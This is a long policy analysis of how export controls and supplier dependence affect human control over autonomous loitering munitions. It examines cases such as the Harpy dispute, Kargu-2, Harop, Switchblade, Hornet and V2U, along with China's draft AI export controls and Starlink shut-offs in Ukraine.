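Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic conclude that the directive "does nothing to curb the proliferation" of autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch adds that the United States loses exclusive control of them once they leave the country. The first criticism fairly describes the sales clause, which leaves the export process unchanged, but officials can still use that process to block a sale. The required interface may well go abroad with the weapon, but the American standard for deciding when soldiers may use the weapon does not.

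### Who checks

The Pentagon's Golden Sentry programme monitors weapons sold through the government, and a similar State Department programme, Blue Lantern, covers sales by companies. For the most sensitive items, inspectors check serial numbers against a list and look at how the buyer stores the items. These checks can show that a missile is unaccounted for, but they are much less suited to showing how soldiers used one.

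Even counting exported weapons is difficult during a war. In January 2024 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for more than half, by value, of the specially tracked weapons that the United States had sent to Ukraine. Inspectors could hardly visit the front, and a loitering munition can't be counted after it strikes because it explodes on its target.

To check a buyer's promise that a human approves each target, an inspector would need the control station's records of when the software proposed each target and when someone pressed "confirm". The inspector would also need to know that the software was the version the producer had supplied. Even then, the records would not show whether the operator had looked at the picture before confirming. Most armies at war would probably refuse to hand over such records, because they would reveal a great deal about the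 army's operations.

### Consent to re-export

A buyer usually needs the producer state's permission to pass a weapon on. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles. Germany had bought the ammunition years earlier, but the Swiss condition still applied.

The United States extends the principle to components. A weapon designed and assembled in another country generally needs American consent for export if it contains American military parts. A drone can therefore be subject to several governments' transfer rules, including those of a country whose company made only the guidance unit.

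These rules mattered in a dispute over Harpy drones that China had bought from Israel. China had reportedly bought about a hundred, and by 2004 it had sent some back to Israel. American officials wanted Israel to keep those drones because they worried that China might use them against radars in Taiwan, or against American forces that came to its defence. The Americans considered the work on the drones an upgrade, but Israeli officials described it as maintenance. Israel also stressed that the drones contained no American parts, which would put them outside the American rules on components.

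The United States put pressure on Israel by suspending cooperation on several military projects, including the programme that produced the F-35 fighter. Israel returned the drones without the upgrade, and in August 2005 the two defence ministries signed an understanding on technology exports. Israel passed a stricter law on defence exports in 2007. The United States had neither made nor bought the Harpy, but it stopped the upgrade and helped change Israel's export rules because Israel needed American cooperation more than it needed the Chinese contract.

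Washington objected to China having the drone, and the dispute had little to do with human control. No one seems to have proposed that China could keep it if a person approved each attack. The Harpys were sent back without the upgrade, but they could still select which radars to attack without a person's approval. China also reduced its dependence on Israel, and by 2017 it was displaying its own drone, the ASN-301, which looks very much like the Harpy.

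### Needing the supplier afterwards

The Harpy dispute arose because the drones had gone back to their manufacturer for work. Most complex weapons need spare parts, software updates or new target data from their supplier over the years. A producer state can allow an update that helps a drone recognize a new enemy vehicle and refuse one that lets it attack without confirmation. It can also combine better recognition with a stricter lock on unconfirmed attacks, so that a buyer has to accept the lock to get the better recognition.

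This influence is weaker for cheap drones. An army that buys ten thousand and expects to lose them within months has little need for long-term maintenance, though it does need replacements. A buyer can also stockpile parts, refuse updates or write its own software. Israel's leverage over a Harpy owner was probably greatest when the drones were in Israel.

The producer's instructors can teach operators to check that a apparent target isn't something harmless, such as irrigation pipe, before they press "confirm", and to call off a strike when the image is poor. These habits might outlast the contract, as might any bad ones the operators learn. Because training affects what operators are allowed to do rather than what the weapon can do, the buyer's commanders can reverse it with an order.

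Large producers depend on foreign suppliers too. In August 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to the United States of drone-related goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) describes this as retaliation for American measures that included restrictions on foreign-made drones. An American factory that builds an armed drone under American rules may need a Chinese export licence for some of its parts, although the Chinese decision has nothing to do with how the finished drone selects targets.

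A supplier can cut off AI that runs on its own servers more quickly than it can cut off motors, because the buyer can keep using the motors it has in stock. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from Shenzhen.

### When AI counts as a controlled export

A state that wants to control the software separately from the drone has to do so under export laws that governments wrote mostly for equipment. Governments keep one list of military items and another of *dual-use* items, which have both civilian and military uses, and an exporter needs a licence for anything on either list. Many governments base their lists on those of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that includes the United States and Russia but not China or Israel.

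According to SIPRI, these lists can cover AI as either *software* or *technology*. Software is controlled if a list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. A program that lets a controlled missile recognize ships would be an example of the second kind. Governments interpret the quoted phrase differently, so the same program may need a licence in one country but not in another.

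Technology here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product. It includes blueprints, manuals and models, and could include algorithms and training data. The lists control it only if it is "required" for a controlled item to reach or exceed the performance or functions they describe. Information that is merely useful, such as a machine learning textbook, does not count. The textbook may help an engineer build a seeker, the part of a missile that finds its target, but it would help just as much with fruit-sorting software.

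Software and technology already in the public domain are generally exempt, as is basic scientific research. *Catch-all controls* supplement the lists by covering unlisted items because of where they are going or what the recipient will do with them. SIPRI describes catch-alls for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and for military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. The United States also has broader controls on military customers in some countries, including China and Russia. An ordinary sale of unlisted software to the army of a friendly state would usually fall outside all of these controls.

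### Three files for one drone

Suppose a company in state A sends state B three files, from which B's engineers want to make a drone that recognizes tanks.

The first file is a general vision model that can tell a lorry from a bus. Its developers have published the weights for anyone to download. It is very unlikely to need a licence, because nobody designed it for a weapon, its abilities are not specific to any controlled item, and it is in the public domain. If the company sold the model and kept the weights secret, it would lose the public-domain exemption but would probably still not meet the "specially designed" and "required" tests for control. A catch-all control might apply if B were under an arms embargo.

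The second file holds 40,000 labelled images of tanks and is much harder to classify. SIPRI suggests looking at how far the preparation of the data reveals a purpose. If the company had gathered museum photographs from the internet and marked each one "tank" or "not tank", a historian or a toy manufacturer could use the set, and it would be hard to call it "required" for a weapon. If the pictures were instead thermal images taken from above, at the angle from which the drone dives, and labelled with the model of tank and the weak points in its armour, the set would be closely tied to what a controlled seeker has to do. An official could then reasonably ask for a licence, though the company's lawyer could plausibly dispute the need for one.

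The third file is the finished target-recognition model, which the company has trained on those thermal images and adjusted to the drone's camera. If the drone is on the military list, this model is very likely software "specially designed" for its use, and state A would probably require a licence to export it, even though the company started from the free model in the first file. Posting the model online may not remove the need for a licence, since publication can count as an export of controlled software.

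The classification would be the same whether the drone waits for an operator's approval or attacks as soon as the model finds a match. The "confirm" lock is a separate, perhaps very short, piece of code. If A's company sends B a patch that removes it, that patch is probably also software "specially modified" for a weapon, so A's officials could refuse to let it be exported. But if B's own engineers write the patch, nothing crosses a border and A's export law does not apply.

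The rules are also hard to enforce, because the company can email all three files or put them on a shared server without any customs officer seeing them. SIPRI notes that authorities may need specialized audits and digital forensics to find a violation, and that some researchers do not realize they are exporters. It adds that many arms manufacturers collect and label their own data or commission a dataset for a particular product, which makes the military purpose easier for officials to establish.

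### Does any control list measure autonomy?

Some control lists use the degree of autonomy as a criterion, but almost never for the kind of autonomy that matters here. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states that coordinates controls on missiles and drones, refers in one entry to drones with autonomous flight control and navigation. Wassenaar's dual-use list has an entry for uncrewed submersibles designed to set a course without real-time human help. The US Munitions List includes control systems for drone swarms, in which drones interact to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to coordinate their targeting.

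The American swarm entry comes closest to addressing the human role in an attack, but it covers swarms whether or not they wait for a person's approval. The other two entries concern navigation, which is separate from target selection. A cargo drone can navigate by itself without ever selecting a target, and a weapon that an operator steers by hand until the last minute may then choose among several vehicles.

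None of these well-known lists makes a licence depend on whether a person has to approve each attack. SIPRI likewise finds no convention or clear norm on autonomy in weapons that translates into export-control obligations, although the Arms Trade Treaty sets general criteria for refusing arms exports. SIPRI suggests that states specify which military uses of AI should trigger controls, and gives integration into fully autonomous weapons as a possible example.

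An export rule for drones that can attack autonomously would be hard to write. If it covered only drones sold with an autonomous mode enabled, a manufacturer could sell a drone with that mode locked and let the buyer's engineers remove the lock. If it covered every drone that could attack autonomously after a software change, it might include almost any drone with a camera and a decent processor. Officials would need to consider how hard the lock is to remove, which is not a criterion in today's export control lists.

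### China's draft controls

A Chinese proposal of 16 October 2026 has made the broad version of the claim harder to defend. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They include models, computing clusters and *agents*, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks. The draft would ban exports of agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

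The magazine journalist 荣 (2026) gives the draft's technical thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. The ban would cover high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for sensitive uses such as defence. Other agents would need a licence if, for example, they could break a job into a chain of at least 20 subtasks and complete 90% of them, or if at least 60 of them could work together at once. The thresholds also include accuracy requirements. One of the categories is "autonomous planning", so the draft uses a degree of autonomy as a criterion.

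The 20-subtask threshold doesn't measure whether a human is in the loop, however. A Harpy detects a radar and dives at it, which takes fewer than 20 subtasks. An agent that drafts a long plan for an air campaign could exceed the threshold even if an officer approves every line. By this measure, the planning agent would be more autonomous than the Harpy, even though only the Harpy can attack without anyone's approval.

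One reason the Chinese government gives for its export controls is to keep AI under human control. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that controls on dangerous technologies, such as AI that writes malicious code, should help do this, according to 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. But the thresholds that 荣 lists measure performance. They would help China keep its most capable systems at home without requiring foreign users to supervise the systems that can still be exported.

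The draft may also affect finished weapons less than the ban on defence agents suggests. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the announcement by China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) requires exporters to register transfers of ownership of a technology, licences to use it abroad, and cases in which its owner comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other categories. Selling a finished drone does not clearly fit any of the current ones, and China has separate controls on arms exports. A deal that lets a foreign factory build the drone and adapt its software fits much better. The draft might therefore make it harder to get the know-how to modify a Chinese drone than to buy the drone itself.

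Exporters who register must state the technology's intended use and the receiving country, so Chinese officials will at least have a chance to notice a military customer. Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

The draft has wide exceptions. Its controls on large models do not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, or running a lightweight version on a local device, according to the spokesperson. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. 荣 gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model that ranks among the world's ten best and would meet one of the draft's criteria for restriction. Its developers have published its weights in full, so a foreign arms manufacturer can download it and build a targeting or planning system on it without asking Beijing for a licence.

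## Did the human stay in control once exported weapons reached the battlefield?

Armies have used imported loitering munitions in several recent wars, but outsiders rarely know whether a person approved each strike. They can usually learn which drone flew, who made it and how the manufacturer describes the operator's job. Only the crew and their commanders know which mode the drone was in, and they have good reasons to hide that from the enemy.

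### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small loitering munition with four rotors. It became famous in 2021 because of one paragraph by a UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya. In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli had driven back the troops of a rival general, Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that armed drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

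The paragraph does not confirm that a machine killed people without a human decision, though many readers took it as the first confirmed case. It gives no date or place for an attack by a Kargu-2 acting alone and identifies nobody killed by one. The word "or" leaves open whether Kargu-2s or ordinary remotely piloted drones chased the convoys. The experts did not explain how they knew about the programming. A drone that attacks without a data link might have picked its own target, or it might have finished a dive at a lorry that an operator had already marked. The panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone found its own target, while "remotely engaged" suggests that a person was controlling it.

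Later accounts are often more definite than the panel's report. *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), an opinion article in Singapore's The Straits Times, says the panel found that a Turkish drone had attacked retreating fighters without any human making a decision. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* is more careful, calling the drone's operating mode unclear, but it names Haftar's soldiers as the drone's users when they were its targets. Just Security attributes the claim of full autonomy to "some analysts" and notes that STM disputes it.

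STM says a human operator carries out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish. Its chief executive told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in 2021 that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in denying the story, and it had previously advertised an autonomous mode. Both claims could be accurate if "autonomous" referred to flying and tracking, but outsiders cannot check this without the software.

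Turkish diplomats' support for meaningful human control therefore can't be shown to have affected anything in Libya. The arms embargo was a transfer rule that clearly covered the drone, but it failed to keep the drone out. The panel concluded that Turkey had broken the embargo by delivering the drone.

### Israeli drones in Azerbaijani and Indian hands

Before its 2020 war with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan bought several types of Israeli loitering munition, including Israel Aerospace Industries' Harop. The Harop was developed from the radar-hunting Harpy, with a camera added. The company markets it as having a human in the loop, meaning that an operator watches the video, picks the target and can call off the dive. But the Harop can also home in on radar signals, and when it does, it may need no more human help than the Harpy.

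Azerbaijan's defence ministry published many films of its drone strikes during the war. Some came from the cameras of loitering munitions and ran almost until impact, so in those attacks the video link was working and an operator could probably have intervened. The films do not show anyone approving the strike. They are also a biased sample, because a drone that lost its link before diving would have sent back no film of the dive. Many of the war's best-known strikes came instead from the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, a remotely piloted drone that drops guided bombs.

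In 2017 Israel's defence ministry suspended the licence of an Israeli company, Aeronautics, to sell its Orbiter 1K drone to Azerbaijan, after a complaint that the company's staff had tried to attack an Armenian position with the drone during a demonstration, at the customer's request. Aeronautics denied it, and the ministry restored the licence in 2019. The dispute was about Israelis taking part in another country's conflict, and it did not establish that an Azerbaijani operator had to approve each attack.

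India also owns Harops. When it fought Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 of them by the second day. India's government said its forces had struck air defence radars and put one system at Lahore out of action, but didn't name the weapon. The wreckage Pakistan displayed is fairly good evidence that India used the Harop, though it shows almost nothing about how. If the targets were radars, the crews could have used the camera to choose each one or let the drones home in on whatever was transmitting. Indian media also credited the SkyStriker, another Israeli design, which a joint venture assembles in Bengaluru.

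In both wars, the main reason to think that a person made the final decision to strike is the maker's description of the Harop. Israel does not publish a rule on the human role or the conditions of its export licences, so outsiders cannot tell whether Azerbaijan or India had promised anything about human control.

### Switchblade and Altius

The evidence that the human stayed in control is better for two models of the Switchblade drone that the United States sent to Ukraine. Soldiers launch the Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, from a tube. The operator watches its video, selects a target and can call off the attack late in the dive. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the larger model, the Switchblade 600, could keep chasing a selected target by themselves if the data link failed. Operators still flew them for most of the mission and gave up control only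 at the final dive. The German research institute GIGA (2026) classifies the Switchblade in Ukraine as a weapon with a human in the loop.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons came too late to explain this design in the first Switchblades, which the US Army ordered in 2011. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012. It may have influenced the Switchblade 600, which came out years later, because its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons gives any company hoping to sell to the Pentagon a reason to leave target selection to the operator. But AeroVironment also had practical reasons to do so, since for years software was much worse than a trained soldier at telling one vehicle from another.

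Anduril's Altius is a more interesting test because the drone can reportedly fly a whole mission alone, yet its operator still approves each target. Anduril describes groups of drones that recognize and track targets and coordinate their attacks under a single operator. Just Security concludes that the system's design and operating procedures both keep a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. That conclusion rests largely on Anduril's own account, although no well-known report contradicts it. The Altius may also have made few attacks in Ukraine. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using it in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets.

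### Why jamming favours autonomy

An operator who has to approve a strike needs a working link just before the attack, when the link is often weakest. The operator may be tens of kilometres away. As the drone approaches, the signal from a jammer mounted on the target vehicle gets stronger, but the operator's does not. Hills and buildings may also block the operator's signal as the drone descends.

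AI can make drones much more accurate. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small first-person-view drones hit their targets 30% to 50% of the time, and new pilots as little as 10%, mainly because of jamming, The Christian Science Monitor reported in 2024. The official expected AI to raise the rate to about 80%. If one hit destroys one target, an army trying to destroy ten needs 20 to 33 drones at the jammed rate, up to about 100 with new pilots, and 12 or 13 at the predicted rate. A country short of drones and pilots therefore has a strong reason to put the software on board.

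The argument supports some kinds of software more than others. If an operator marks a tank and then loses the link when the drone is two hundred metres from it, the drone only has to track the tank and steer into it. Soldiers call this terminal guidance, and a person has still chosen the target. A Ukrainian pilot in Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) described a strike at 20 kilometres, on what looked like a Russian tank, that would have failed without such assistance. If the link fails before anyone has seen a target, terminal guidance is useless, and the drone has to find and choose a target by itself or abort the attack.

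Jamming near the target gives armies a reason to automate the last few hundred metres of an attack, and jamming across the whole search area gives them a reason to automate the choice of target. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who now finances military drones, does not separate these cases in an interview with Gardels in *AI & Drones*. He argues that a drone that loses its link either becomes useless or finishes the attack on its own, and that every serious military will prefer the second outcome. That is probably right if an operator has already picked the target. It is less obvious if the drone is still searching, since an army might reasonably rather lose a cheap drone than hit one of its own lorries.

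Armies can also protect the link. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them, which radio jammers cannot affect, although the cable limits the range and can snag or break. Other drones use satellite terminals or unusual frequencies. These methods let an operator approve strikes under heavy jamming, but a satellite link makes the army depend on whoever controls the satellites.

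Armies have reasons besides jamming to want autonomy. An officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov, interviewed in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, estimated that electronic warfare accounts for only about 10% of efforts to stop drones. Nets, interceptor drones and soldiers with shotguns make up much of the rest. The officer added that onboard AI lets a crew launch several drones at once and coordinate their attacks. An army with too few pilots would want this even without jamming.

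### Who makes the Hornet, and does it attack without approval?

The Hornet is the most important recent case because an American company makes it, Ukraine uses it in very large numbers, and its software can apparently complete an attack alone. Schmidt founded the manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, which has changed its name several times, confusing some reports. *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026), a France 24 investigation reprinted by Modern Ghana, notes that the company was called Swift Beat when it agreed to supply Ukraine in July 2025. It has also been called Project Eagle.

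The Hornet drone has a wingspan of about two metres, costs roughly $5,000 to $6,000 and carries a warhead of up to 4.5 kilograms. Ukrainian units mostly use it against lorries, fuel tankers and other supply vehicles far behind the Russian front. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reported, citing a defence source, that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, or over a hundred a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting that Perennial Autonomy had developed itself.

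The claim that Hornets attack without human approval spread in June 2026. The Straits Times article described Hornets around Mariupol locking on to targets and hitting them without human intervention, but it does not say how its writer knew this. Earlier that month, Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) had reported a more detailed account from Ukraine's defence ministry. In that account, an operator flies the drone to a chosen square on the map, where the onboard system takes over navigation and targeting. The system locates the drone by comparing the ground with stored satellite pictures, recognizes military equipment, marks a target and steers the dive. The account does not say whether the drone waits for somebody to approve the marked target before it dives.

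The Azov officer told TWZ that the Hornet's AI can identify and attack a target without the operator's involvement, but that Azov's policy is that the operator alone should decide to strike. Asked whether this meant a "man in the loop", the officer said yes, and added that "technically men can be out of this loop". This is the best public evidence on the Hornet, since the officer runs the operations and volunteered that the drone could do more than the policy allows.

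The officer's account still has weaknesses. The officer was anonymous, had an obvious interest in making the campaign look responsible, and said at one point that a person "usually" takes the final decision, which allows for exceptions. The policy was also Azov's, and the officer did not claim to speak for other Ukrainian units, which hunt along their own sections of road. A national rule would help here, but CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon in law or policy.

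Other evidence mostly supports the officer's account of what the Hornet can do but doesn't settle how it is used. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which drew partly on Russian examinations of wreckage, described an operator who sees on-screen prompts about detected targets and decides which one to attack. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told France 24 that the drone can select a target even without a connection to its pilot, but that the exact role of AI remains unclear. A year earlier, the institute's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* had found that drones with machine vision still relied on people to tell targets apart, so the technology appears to have changed quickly.

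Even when an operator approves the strike, they may have little time to think. Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet's cameras pick up a target from 300 to 500 metres away on average, and that the drone cruises at 100 to 120 kilometres an hour. If it flies straight at the target, it covers that distance in about 9 to 18 seconds. In that time, an operator might notice that the software has labelled a bus a "military lorry", or send the drone round for a second look, but an operator watching several drones might accept the software's label and would still count as a human in the loop.

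The company declined to discuss the Hornet's piloting system with France 24. Tens of thousands of another of its products, the Bumblebee quadcopter, went to Ukraine. Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*, quotes a source close to the company as saying that the Bumblebee was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous" and that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement. If that policy also covers the Hornet, it is hard to reconcile with the Azov officer's account, unless Ukrainian crews have access to a mode that the company does not want them to use. Schmidt forecasts that people will increasingly be "on the loop", supervising attacks without authorizing each shot.

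Buyers can also modify weapons substantially after delivery. The basic Hornet has a range of about 50 kilometres. Azov's technicians changed its engine and fitted satellite communications, and the officer said the modified drones could reach 250 kilometres. That range would let them search for targets along highways deep behind the front, where more of the traffic may be civilian. The officer did not mention any changes to the targeting software. But the modifications show that a producer can assume little about where and how a buyer will use its drone, even if it comes with a sensible interface.

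Russian accounts of the Hornet are less useful. In July 2026 the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin told Russian state media that the Americans had left the choice and destruction of targets entirely to program code, so the drone might hit a civilian bus (Фещук, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). By October he was dismissing the Hornet's "smart AI" as a myth and describing preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). The statements are compatible, since a weapon can select targets without modern AI, as the Harpy does with preset rules. But both suit Russia, the country the Hornet is attacking, because they make the drone sound reckless or unimpressive.

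Public evidence indicates that the Hornet can strike without human approval, but at least one large Ukrainian formation says it does not allow this. Nobody has publicly documented a Hornet strike that no person approved. With more than 10,000 drones, there has probably been at least one, but this is a guess about how soldiers act under pressure.

### The V2U and its foreign parts

Russia builds the V2U drone for its own use, so no exporter could set rules for the finished weapon. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that the drone selects its own targets and that Russia had begun using it by February 2025. The V2U reportedly navigates by comparing camera pictures with stored images of the ground, and it can complete an attack when jamming has cut its radio link. The intelligence report does not establish how often Russian crews let it choose targets.

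Ukrainian intelligence examined the V2U's electronics and found mostly foreign commercial parts. The main computer was a Chinese board carrying a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots, cameras and other machines that must process images quickly. The module has no "confirm" lock because it is not a weapon. It runs whatever program the customer loads, and the customer here was a Russian drone manufacturer. The rules in Directive 3000.09 on interfaces, testing and human judgment could not apply at any stage.

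American export controls did apply. Since 2022 the United States has heavily restricted sales of advanced electronics to Russia, but small modules are easy to resell through other countries. The controls also govern only where the part goes. If they had worked perfectly, they might have made the V2U slower to build or worse at recognizing vehicles, but they could not have required a Russian operator to approve its attacks.

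*A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports a later case in which Ukrainian investigators found a Jetson Orin and unencrypted object-recognition software in a downed Russian drone. The drone may not have been a V2U. Readable software is unusually good evidence because engineers can see which objects it is built to recognize and perhaps whether it needs a command before attacking. If it needs none, there is little doubt that the drone could attack on its own. To show that it did so in a particular attack, investigators would still have to rule out that an operator had picked the target.

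In an independent assessment in September, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026), McAuliffe judged that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, although both countries had fielded semi-autonomous ones and were moving quickly towards full autonomy. That assessment does not rule out that some V2Us attacked on their own.

### Why outsiders can rarely verify the mode

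A drone looks the same in the air whether or not it is waiting for human approval to strike. In many designs the difference is one software setting, and the explosion is the same either way. According to The National Interest, the Kargu-2 and two Russian loitering munitions, the KUB-BLA and the Lancet-3, may be able to operate autonomously without anyone using that ability.

Wreckage can show that a drone had a camera, a fast processor and a radio, but all three are consistent with either human or autonomous control. The software, the most informative part, is often missing. Russian forces captured and dismantled a Hornet drone but did not get its software, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. Shumlianskyi reports that the drone also has a programmable self-destruct mode.

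Video is not much better evidence of whether a human stayed in control. Forces News' *Hornet drones on the hunt for targets* describes a film in which the label on a Hornet drone's target changes from "Manual" to "Unknown" to "Veh Arm", apparently short for an armoured vehicle, before the drone strikes. The film shows software classifying a vehicle, but not whether an operator pressed a button between the last label and the dive. Khomenko's *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* covers similar footage from April 2026, but footage like this does not justify the headline's claim that the drone hunts on its own.

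The enemy's reactions are also ambiguous evidence about human control. Russian crews have painted lorries with zebra stripes to confuse recognition software, so they evidently believe the software matters. But the stripes would be worth trying even if a person approved every strike, since the software might not flag the lorry to the operator.

Loose terminology also makes it harder to tell whether a human stayed in control. CSIS found that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", so a Ukrainian statement that an autonomous drone hit a convoy may mean only that nobody was on board. A Russian security source quoted by the state agency TASS said in September 2026 that most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously, but meant that they follow routes people programmed in advance. Even careful classifications usually cover weapon models rather than individual attacks. GIGA's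 list classifies the Harpy as a weapon with the human out of the loop, but one version let an operator assign it a particular radar as a target.

Nearly every witness has an interest in how these weapons are described. Manufacturers advertise autonomy to buyers and play it down to journalists. Soldiers want to seem both effective and lawful, and their enemies prefer to describe them as reckless. Statements against the speaker's own interest, such as the Azov officer's admission that the Hornet could attack without a person, deserve more weight. The control station's records would be better evidence than any testimony, and investigators would also want them when deciding who was responsible for a mistaken strike, but armies at war are unlikely to release them.

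| Weapon and war | Human role the maker describes | Use reported | Evidence of the mode used | Did a producer state's rule demonstrably shape the human role? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Operator carries out the strike | Possibly attacked without a data link | Weak: one ambiguous UN paragraph, denied by STM | No |
| Harop and other Israeli munitions, Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Operator in the loop for the Harop, which can also home in on radars | Some strikes had a working video link | Weak: films that one side selected | No |
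| Harop, India and Pakistan, 2025 | Same | Mode unknown | Very weak: wreckage and rival statements | No |
| Switchblade, Ukraine, from 2022 | Operator selects the target and can abort | Human in the loop | Fairly good: consistent accounts of the design | No, though a rule may have influenced later models |
| Altius, Ukraine, from 2023 | Marketed as on the loop; operator makes the final call | Human in the loop | Moderate: mainly the maker's word | No, though influence is plausible |
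| Hornet, Ukraine, 2026 | No public statement on approval | Human in the loop in Azov, by policy; can strike alone | Moderate: one first-hand interview | No |
| V2U, Ukraine, from 2025 | No public statement; Russia makes and uses it | Reported to select its own targets | Moderate on capacity, weak on actual use | No: the foreign suppliers made only parts |

A producer state's rule has not been shown to have shaped the human role in any of these seven cases. The Switchblade and the Altius come closest, because their American makers left the final decision to an operator and that arrangement apparently stayed in place when the drones went abroad. But no public evidence shows that the makers did this because of an American rule, and the first Switchblades were older than the rule. The Hornet is the only case where someone has publicly described a rule deciding whether a person approves each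 strike, and that rule belonged to the Ukrainian corps flying the Hornet.

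## What happens when a supplier changes the rules during a war?

A supplier that runs a service a weapon depends on can change what the weapon does long after the sale, and the change can sometimes take effect within hours. The supplier can cut a satellite link, stop sending images, refuse an update or close an account, and its government can often order it to. This *supplier shut-off* is much stronger than a promise in a sales contract because it doesn't need the buyer's cooperation. Its effect on human control depends on which service the supplier cuts off.

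| Service | What the army loses | Likely effect on the human role |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data link | Video from the weapon and commands to it | Nobody can approve or stop a strike, so the weapon either aborts or acts alone |
| Satellite images and intelligence | Recent knowledge of where targets are | A person still approves strikes but knows less |
| Updates and target data | Recognition of new enemy equipment | Operators have to catch more of the software's mistakes |
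| Cloud storage, or AI on the supplier's servers | The software, and perhaps the army's own data | Staff do the work themselves or switch to another model |
| AI model on the army's own servers | Later versions only | Little change at first |

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, a satellite internet network owned by the American company SpaceX, began working in Ukraine in late February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion. Ukrainian units soon used it to send drone video to artillery crews and to steer some of the drones. SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, had a lot of influence over where Starlink worked.

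In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive boats towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. According to Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, the boats relied on SpaceX's Starlink, lost their connection near the coast and washed ashore without exploding. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage. He then corrected the account, saying that coverage near Crimea was already off and that Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to turn it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

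Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. According to its sources, Musk told an engineer in late September 2022 to cut coverage in areas that included parts of the Kherson region, where Ukraine was advancing, and staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian troops lost communications and drone surveillance, and long-range artillery crews struggled to aim. An attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine retook the town that November. SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and most of the sources were anonymous.

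In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink, because it had never intended the service to be a weapon. In effect, the company had written a deployment rule for a foreign army. One drawback is that a limit on the link affects only drones that need one, mostly those that a person steers or watches, so it would not stop a drone that flies a preset route and picks its own target.

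Later that year the Pentagon took on a contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, which gave the US government more say over the service. But Ukraine still depended on Starlink. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's entire front line would collapse without it, and promised never to turn it off. That July a technical fault interrupted the network worldwide for about two and a half hours. Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had gone down along the whole front and that units had carried out missions without video feeds. Many crews steer by their own radio link, so the people who lost video were probably commanders further back.

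SpaceX has also used its control of Starlink in Ukraine's favour. Russian units had obtained terminals through intermediaries and mounted some on attack drones. In early February 2026, working with Ukraine's defence ministry, SpaceX stopped terminals from working when they moved above a certain speed, then blocked those in Ukraine that the government had not registered. Russian communications suffered, and Ukrainian troops made unusually quick local gains that month. The Institute for the Study of War linked the gains to the disrupted communications, though Moscow was also slowing Telegram, a messaging service many Russian soldiers relied on.

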